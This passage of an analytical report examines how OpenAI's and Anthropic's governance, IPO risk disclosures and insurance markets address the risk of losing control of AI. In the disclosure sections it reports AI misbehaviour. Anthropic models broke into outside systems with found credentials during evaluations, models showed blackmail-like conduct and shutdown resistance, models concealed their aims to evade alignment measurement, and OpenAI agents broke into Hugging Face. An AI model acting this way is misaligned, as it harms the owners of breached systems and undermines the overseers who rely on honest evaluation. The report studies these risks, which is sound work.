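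In April 2026 the companies dropped that condition. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, however far its technology advances. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies no longer have to agree on what counts as AGI. The old terms didn't price in the risk of losing control, because they depended on what a system could do or earn, and a system can become far more capable without anyone losing control of it.

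### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions. On paper, the Foundation could therefore stop the release of a profitable model, and neither Microsoft nor any other shareholder could appoint new directors to release it.

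Most of the people who would have to give that order also sit on the company's board. At the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director not on the company's board, though he attends its meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said a second director would also be off the company's board within a year. The other directors have to oversee the business and also judge when to act against its interests.

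Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whose paper with Idan Reiter is the subject of Gioino's article, doubts that the directors are much more constrained than they were before the restructuring. He also suspects that the structure could change again, and would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation.

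### Who can stop a model at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives them a legal defense if they stop a profitable model, but it doesn't require them to stop one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not other people whom an AI system might harm, can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Shareholders of a listed company never need more than $2 million of shares to sue.

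Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. A discount would be reasonable for an investor who expected the duty to reduce sales without making the company safer. If the duty also lowered the hazard rate, the discount could disappear.

Voting rights matter more than the public-benefit duty because they determine who balances the competing interests. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and Anthropic's prospectus describe five classes of shares.

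| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
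| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

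The founders' single Class F share outvotes all the public shareholders together, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

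These rules make it fairly easy for Anthropic's management to stop a model. Amodei doesn't need a shareholder vote to withdraw a product or delay training, as he showed in November. Public investors who object can sell their shares, complain or sue, but they can't elect a board that would reverse the decision. Only the existing directors could overrule or dismiss him.

The Trust would find it harder to stop a model that management wants to release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would therefore have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. The new directors could then order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. That could take weeks, which might be too long if the model were already causing harm.

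The Trust's board majority has also been less secure than it sounds. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by early October one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over stopping a model.

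Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule even a united Trust. Before the IPO, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Fried considered this a strength because he expected trustees to use their power more carefully if they knew investors could remove them. But the threat of removal might also make trustees back down when they were right, which is a weakness for anyone worried about losing control of AI. Outsiders can't check exactly how anyone could dissolve the Trust because, as loops notes, the trust agreement is not public.

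The founders would bear some of the cost of a halt. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. At the record price of December 3, each holding was worth about $29 billion, and a 10% fall would have cost each founder $2.9 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so most of that loss would fall on the causes they plan to support. This probably makes a costly halt easier for them to accept than it would be for an investor who plans to keep the money, though they still have a reason to want more to give away.

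Investors have often accepted founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over the three years after their IPOs, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But this is weak evidence about how investors would react to a halt in development. Founders in those companies mostly used their votes to pursue growth that impatient shareholders might have refused to fund, whereas Anthropic's founders might use theirs to give up growth.

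### The failed removal of Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to use its powers under the capped-profit structure by dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part because of safety concerns. The directors had a clear legal right to do this, and investors could not vote to stop them.

Employees stopped the directors instead. Nearly all of the 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Gioino reports, and within days the board reversed its decision and Altman returned. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and several prominent researchers later left to start their own companies. Fried describes the result as the opposite of what the directors wanted, because Altman stayed and the people they might have relied on to restrain him left.

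The episode shows that a board can't stop AI development if the people who do it can carry on somewhere else. Microsoft already had licences to OpenAI's technology and plenty of computing capacity, so the employees' threat to move there was credible. Employees also held stakes in OpenAI whose value was at risk. They had signed agreements that put the mission first, but those agreements didn't require them to stay.

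It is less clear what would happen if a board tried to stop a particular model. In 2023, OpenAI's directors removed a popular leader and gave the staff little explanation. Employees might accept an order to withdraw a model that had escaped from its test environment, especially if they had seen the evidence, but they might resist if the evidence were ambiguous and a rival was about to release something similar. Dissolving the Trust at Anthropic would take formal votes, but the company's employees could put pressure on the board without those votes by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did.

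Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company with guardians who could overrule investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel. The comparison with a dangerous AI system is distant, but there too the guardians had the formal power to decide and could not make their decision last, because it cost the owners more than they would tolerate.

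### OpenAI's postponed IPO

OpenAI also cited safety when it decided not to go public in 2026. On September 11, Altman told *Fortune* that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He defended OpenAI's complicated structure by saying that the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He said that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" and that nobody should risk "losing control of the future to AI" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

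The case for staying private is plausible. Managers of a listed company see its share price every day, as do employees who own shares. If stopping a model cut the price by a fifth in an afternoon, managers would face more pressure to restart it than at a company whose valuation changes only when it raises money. The timing of the interview is also consistent with this concern, since it came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and days after Coxon's resignation.

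But OpenAI had been considering a 2027 IPO for months, for other reasons. On June 8, it announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). By the end of that month, Altman was reportedly rejecting an earlier listing at a lower price and holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Ma cites a report that SpaceX's IPO was a major consideration, because the company's shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. War with Iran had also unsettled the markets.

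In August, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, noted that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, therefore gave valuation, readiness and safety as three explanations for much the same date. As she says, the safety explanation could still be true. But the delay is poor evidence that OpenAI would give up money for safety, because waiting may have looked like the better financial choice anyway.

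Later events are consistent with both accounts. In November, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes reported that by December 1 the expected date was the first half of 2027. A company whose private fundraising has fallen short has good reason to postpone an IPO even if it has no worries about safety.

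When reports of the delay emerged in June, shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%. SoftBank could not appoint directors to bring the share sale forward, so on this question OpenAI's structure protected management from an important investor. But postponing a share sale doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability. Such a pause would reduce its revenue and perhaps weaken its position against competitors.

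Going public doesn't rule out such a pause either. Anthropic announced its training delay ten days after its IPO closed, and its shares rose that day. It is therefore unclear whether its founders could have held to the decision if the price had been falling.

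## What developers tell investors about losing control

Anthropic's public shareholders can't order a halt or elect a board that would. US securities law protects them mainly by requiring the company to tell them what they are buying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't judge whether a company is safe or whether its shares are fairly priced. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its S-1 that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

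### What the law requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the contents of a filing, requires a company to describe its "risk factors", the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. The company must explain how each risk affects it, and the rule discourages warnings that any company could give. If the risk factors run past 15 pages, the company must also summarise them in no more than two pages.

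A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That standard is hard to apply to an event that may never happen, a problem the Supreme Court addressed in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A company called Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold at a lower price before the merger sued. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on both the probability of the merger and the size of its effect on the company.

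By that test, even a small chance of losing control is worth disclosing. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.11 trillion, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1.1 billion. That is about twice the company's unadjusted third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which any lawyer would include in the disclosures. But the Court set no numerical cut-off, so companies have to judge for themselves.

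Extinction fits the materiality test badly. The harm could hardly be greater, but materiality concerns investment decisions, and extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer one share to another. Before the filing, the website The State of AI said lawyers could call a warning about extinction "the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error".

### Why a warning also protects the seller

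Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misled them about something material. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. They can recover at most the offer price minus what the shares are worth when they sue or, if they have already sold, the sale price. If Anthropic had concealed an escaped model and its shares then fell to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the IPO. The company would pay much of that, so its shareholders at the time would bear the cost.

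An accurate warning defeats most such claims, because buyers can't easily argue that Anthropic hid a danger it had described to them. Companies warn about almost everything, since adding a risk factor takes a lawyer a few hours and leaving one out could cost billions. A warning is therefore a poor guide to how likely management thinks the event is.

The law also discourages companies from giving numerical forecasts when they go public. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects forecasts from most private lawsuits, as long as the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded IPOs, where investors have no earlier forecasts to compare. Courts give IPO forecasts some protection under an older doctrine, but that protection is less certain.

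If Anthropic had put the chance of a serious failure by 2030 at 2% and one then happened, investors could look for internal evidence of a higher figure. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A plaintiff would have much less to attack in a warning that a failure "could" happen. Anthropic can use the safe harbour for its first annual report, due in early 2027, so legal risk will soon be a weaker excuse for vagueness.

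Section 11 claims expire three years after an offering, so claims over Anthropic's IPO expire in November 2029. At the 4-point gap used earlier, nearly 90% of the company's value comes from cash expected after that date. If Anthropic lost control of a system in 2035, shareholders would have to rely on its later filings and prove that it had misled them knowingly or recklessly. If the loss of control were irreversible, there might be no court to hear their case. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers much more reason to disclose near-term, survivable failures than the most damaging ones.

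### What Anthropic disclosed

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Much of that space covers competition, suppliers, lawsuits and taxes, as in any prospectus.

The passages on loss of control begin with the growing independence of AI systems. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that misaligned or self-preserving systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its systems might work faster than human reviewers could follow. It also said that misaligned behaviour by the Claude models that help with its coding and safety research could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". That phrase is close to this report's definition of loss of control, but it does not specify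 how quickly Anthropic could correct the problem.

Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims or behaviour. This matters more to a valuation than most of the other warnings, because an investor who hopes that Anthropic will notice rising danger and slow down is relying on those measurements. If the measurements get worse as the models improve, the hazard rate could rise without anyone at the company noticing.

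Some disclosures describe past events. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator rights, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown.

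Those incidents are the most useful part for an investor because they are facts, which a company can't invent as filler. They show that contained failures had already reached outsiders' computers. But four incidents don't help much in estimating the chance of a much larger one, especially when the number of evaluations that ran without trouble is unknown.

The warnings about the most serious risks don't include the quantities that a valuation needs. Neither Nolan nor Mills reports a probability, an estimate of the possible loss or a worked scenario, such as what a six-month order to stop selling Claude would cost. The statement that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe didn't include an amount either. An investor using the three-outcome formula would have to supply p₂, p₃ and V₂ herself.

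Anthropic grades some of these risks in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August for a safety audience. The report argued that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models was "very unlikely", and that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If those phrases mean 5% and 65%, the chance that a model is badly misaligned and that the safeguards would fail is 5% × 35%, or about 1.8%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%, about a ninth as large. Both figures are upper limits on the chance of catastrophe by this route, since a misaligned model that could get past the safeguards might still do no great harm. They also apply only to the models Anthropic had by mid-July, which will be obsolete long before the company receives most of its expected cash.

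Such reassurance is missing from the risk factors because SEC staff routinely ask companies to remove it, so that investors see each danger plainly. An investor who reads only the risk factors therefore sees the reasons for worry but not the company's reasons for thinking the danger is low.

### The threshold for faster research

Before its IPO, Anthropic twice rewrote its warning about AI speeding up the development of better AI, which is also the company's plan for growth. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

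*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's disclosures to investors. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it happened. On November 2, it added that it had missed one in the past and "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

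The change from "may" to "has" matters because a company that describes a past event as a mere possibility can mislead investors even if every sentence is literally true. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet because the company had kept warning of possible privacy failures without revealing that it had already found one in its Google+ social network. Whatever Anthropic's reason for the change, its second version disclosed to buyers as fact what the first had presented as hypothetical.

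Few buyers may have noticed that Anthropic had met the threshold. The November 2 amendment also contained the company's full third-quarter results, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The next amendment came on the day Anthropic published its price range. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that it had met the threshold.

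METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, checked Anthropic's public claims from August by examining internal data and interviewing researchers between August 12 and October 29. The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate of just under two and the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

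The public statement was true but gave the wrong impression, because readers could as easily take "less than two" to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version understated the acceleration and that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. METR's criticism concerns a small difference, but that difference determined whether a safety threshold applied.

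Most of METR's team also judged that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted the public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project.

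Investors could not check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. Including unreleased models makes the acceleration clear. The November 10 filing also did not specify which future models Anthropic expected acceleration from, how much it expected, or when.

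The redacted evidence would help shareholders estimate the hazard rate, but publishing it might also help OpenAI or Google catch up, which would make Anthropic's shares less valuable. A shareholder who cared only about her own money might therefore prefer that Anthropic keep the evidence secret, even from her.

### What other companies disclose

Other companies' risk sections are shorter, but length is a crude measure of danger. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages of a prospectus of more than 250 for its risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). That is about 15% of the document, compared with 28% at Anthropic, and the 38 pages also covered rockets and satellites. Meta's 2012 IPO filing had 15,600 words of risk factors. But Mills's chart also includes Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, at 50,400 words,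 though hardly anyone thinks quantum computers might escape human control. Prospectuses have grown partly because lawyers copy and extend one another's warnings.

The large technology companies have described AI risk in much milder terms. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2023 that unintended consequences of its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy or employment, and could lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. Meta's report for the same year listed problems such as misinformation, bias and copyright infringement. Microsoft warned in its report for fiscal 2024 that poor AI practices, at Microsoft or at other companies, could cause incidents that hurt individuals, customers or society. These warnings are about bad products, and none of them mentions a fear of losing control of AI for good.

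The milder wording at Alphabet and Microsoft is partly reasonable. If a regulator withdrew every AI model, Alphabet could still sell advertising and Microsoft could still sell office software, so a serious failure threatens a smaller fraction of their value. But an irreversible loss of control would ruin Alphabet's shareholders as thoroughly as Anthropic's, and Google also trains frontier models of its own. The milder wording is therefore better evidence of disclosure conventions than of how dangerous the companies' systems are.

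*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Compared with these passages, Anthropic's account of its own models' break-ins is unusually specific.

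### Too alarming or too mild

Reporters were struck by the extent of Anthropic's risk disclosures. Mills called its risk factors the "wildest" in IPO history, and Nolan used the same word. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk". Mowshowitz, however, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine engineering, and tries to sound as normal as it can.

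Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with any other company's, but mild compared with what people at Anthropic say they believe, which is the comparison Mowshowitz makes. In September, according to Ortutay, Amodei warned that AI might be only six to twelve months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. Hubinger was speaking personally and judged current models to be low-risk. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", but did not say who is concerned or how much.

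Hubinger's estimate is more useful for a valuation than Amodei's 10% to 25%, because it covers a specific period. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. With the 4-point gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, an investor who counted extinction as an ordinary loss would value a company about 8% lower if the danger ended after the decade, and about 21% lower if it continued forever. The filing's wording, that AI "could pose" such risks, could equally describe a chance of 10% or 0.001%.

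It is less clear whether Anthropic should have published the number. In *Omnicare*, the Court said that a company need not disclose every employee's disagreement with its stated opinion, and gave the example of a single junior lawyer whose senior colleagues all took the other side. Hubinger is not junior, and the low end of the chief executive's own estimate is also 10%. But Anthropic gave no company estimate for theirs to contradict. By staying vague, it avoided having to explain why an official figure matched its executives' figures or differed from them.

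Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A detailed account of how Claude might cause a disaster would protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but it could help the disaster's victims show that Anthropic had foreseen it. General statements about what AI might do give some protection against both kinds of lawsuit, which may be why Mowshowitz found so many of them.

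The State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and liability, and they mostly did. In one passage quoted by Ortutay, Anthropic warned that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and described the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". The prediction was not entirely right, because the prospectus did include the word "existential". But an analyst would find the regulatory, reputational and liability risks much easier to model, and those cover only contained incidents and serious failures.

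Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he read the S-1, the company would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own. This supports his view, because a buyer who took the prospectus at face value would have underestimated how readily management would give up some speed.

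In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm it could do to everyone else. His register of 103 AI risks includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a doctor in Poland whose skills faded through reliance on software. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement", which he thinks would suit a public benefit corporation.

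This criticism is slightly unfair to the filing, since Item 105 is about risks to an investment. It applies better to relying on securities law to inform the public. Because of limited liability, a prospectus can be complete and still omit most of the damage from a very large accident. Chakravorti's examples are mainly everyday software failures, some of them older than Anthropic, so his register is weaker evidence about loss of control. But he also wants companies to show who checks the AI and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it, which bears directly on loss of control. An investor trying to estimate h would learn more from the answer than from additional warnings.

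### Whether buyers took the warnings into account

Anthropic's shares sold for $83, above the proposed range of $70 to $78, but this is weak evidence that investors ignored the warnings. Anthropic published the warnings on October 26 and the price range on November 10, so investors had already had two weeks to read the warnings when the banks chose the range. The range may have included a discount for the danger. The higher final price shows that demand was stronger than the banks had expected, but it doesn't show what buyers would have paid for the same company without the risk.

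The closest thing to a market reaction came from prediction markets, where people could bet on Anthropic's value before its shares traded. Mowshowitz estimated that the company's implied value fell by about 4% around the filing, and he attributed the fall to slower revenue growth in the third quarter. The fall was too small, and the revenue news too prominent, to tell whether the warnings had any effect.

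Investors may already have known all of this. Amodei had been giving his estimates in public, and Hubinger's had reached the business press six weeks before the filing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentioned Hubinger's estimate on September 10 and printed a set of mock risk factors. If buyers had taken all this into account by October, repeating it formally should not have moved the price. An investor who had subtracted 8% for Hubinger's estimate could still have thought $83 was cheap, and orders for nearly seven times the available shares suggest that many buyers did think so, whatever their reasons.

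Investors may also have treated the warnings as routine. IPO investors have read many warnings about disasters that didn't happen, and a warning without a number is hard to include in a valuation model. Professional analysts were looking for other information. In a June note, PitchBook (2026) listed what it hoped to learn from the S-1, including how Anthropic would spread its computing needs among suppliers after 2029 and how much voting control the Amodeis would have.

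Investors seem to overlook changes in risk factors even at companies they know well. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports with those of the year before. When companies had substantially changed their wording, especially in the risk factors, their share prices barely reacted to the reports, apparently because readers missed the changes, but their returns over the following months were unusually poor. Anthropic's prospectus had far more readers than an average annual report, but the rewritten warning about acceleration was a few sentences in a 240,000-word document.

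On November 10, eight days before selling shares at $83, Anthropic told the buyers that it expected AI to double its pace of progress. An investor worried about control would see this warning as an announcement that the company had met one of its own criteria for danger, while one who believed in the business plan would see evidence that the plan was working. Both could be right, so even an attentive reader might have paid more because of the warning.

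Anthropic's first annual report could provide a better test. The company's shares will have been trading for several months by then, and the safe harbour will protect forecasts that it labels and explains. If the company published a probability for a serious failure, or the cost of a forced halt, without any new information about what its models can do, a sudden change in the share price would show that investors had been using a different number.

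## Why insurers will not cover the largest losses

Anthropic could warn investors about a catastrophe without giving a number, but an insurer needs a number to quote a price. If insurers sold frontier developers full cover against loss of control, the premium would appear in their accounts every year, and an analyst could subtract it like any other cost. In practice, insurers sell developers a little cover for small losses and none for the largest.

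### How a premium is built

A premium has to pay for the losses an insurer expects, its expenses, and the cost of holding capital, the reserve that lets it pay claims in a bad year:

premium = expected loss + expenses + (reserve × cost of capital)

Investors put up the reserve and could lose it, so they want a return on top of what the money earns in safe bonds. Suppose they want 8% a year.

An AI accident with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage would have an expected loss of $100 million a year. But an insurer covering the whole loss would have to hold $100 billion, which costs $8 billion a year at an 8% cost of capital. The premium would be $8.1 billion before expenses, or 81 times the expected loss. That is about 12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, more than its adjusted operating margin.

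Insurers usually avoid this cost by pooling unrelated risks. Suppose the same $100 billion is at stake, but spread across 10,000 businesses, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 million through an AI agent. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, for about ten losses. If the losses are unrelated, more than 21 will occur in fewer than one year in 1,000, so a reserve of $210 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses run the same model and a single fault in it causes the losses. The insurer then pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the remaining year every business claims and it owes the full $100 billion.

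| | Unrelated losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Reserve | $210 million | $100 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $16.8 million | $8 billion |
| Premium per business, before expenses | $11,680 | $810,000 |

Losses that strike many policyholders at once are correlated, and even a weak correlation does damage. If any two policies have a correlation of ρ, the typical variation in the average loss on N policies is

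σ × √((1 − ρ)/N + ρ)

where σ is the variation for a single policy. With 10,000 unrelated policies, pooling reduces the variation to 1% of σ. With a correlation of just 1%, the variation stays at about 10% of σ, and signing up more customers hardly lowers it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, led the study, with co-authors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

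A large insurer could charge less than $8.1 billion, because the same reserve can back several unrelated risks, such as a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake, which seldom happen in the same year. The industry can also pay $100 billion in claims. Insured catastrophe losses worldwide have exceeded that amount in each of the past six years, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. But those losses came from many separate disasters, mostly of kinds that insurers had long records of and had charged premiums to cover. An AI accident could cause the whole loss at once, and it might also reduce the value of the insurers' own investments.

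### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Much of the cover that businesses have for AI is accidental, because insurers wrote most current policies without AI in mind and the wording neither includes nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in this "silent" cover, which insurers have not priced.

Insurers are starting to remove cover for AI from their policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that these exclusions let an insurer refuse claims under a general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, proposed much wider wording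 that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could lose its cover under this wording merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions they filed. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. The law firm Fenwick says others cut cover less visibly, through new definitions or application questions.

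Policies written for human wrongdoing may also fail to cover a loss of control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for damage a rogue agent causes. Eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

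A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Armilla insures each customer for up to $25 million, and AIUC for up to $50 million. Policies of this size suit a contained incident at one customer, such as an agent deleting a database.

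The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses. But the $100 billion accident is 2,000 times as large as AIUC's biggest policy, and having more customers would not help if one fault could hit them all.

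### What the developers have bought

In the October 2025 *Financial Times* article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Criddle and Harris (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy. This is the best-known figure for a developer's own insurance, but another person who knew the policy said the true figure was much lower. CSIS repeats the $300 million figure without mentioning the dispute. Even $300 million would not cover the multibillion-dollar claims that OpenAI already faced.

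Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker that helped OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that "we don't yet have enough capacity" for model providers. Capacity is the capital that insurers are willing to commit to a risk. According to *The coverage gap*, he also said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford thousands of claims caused by one provider's mistake.

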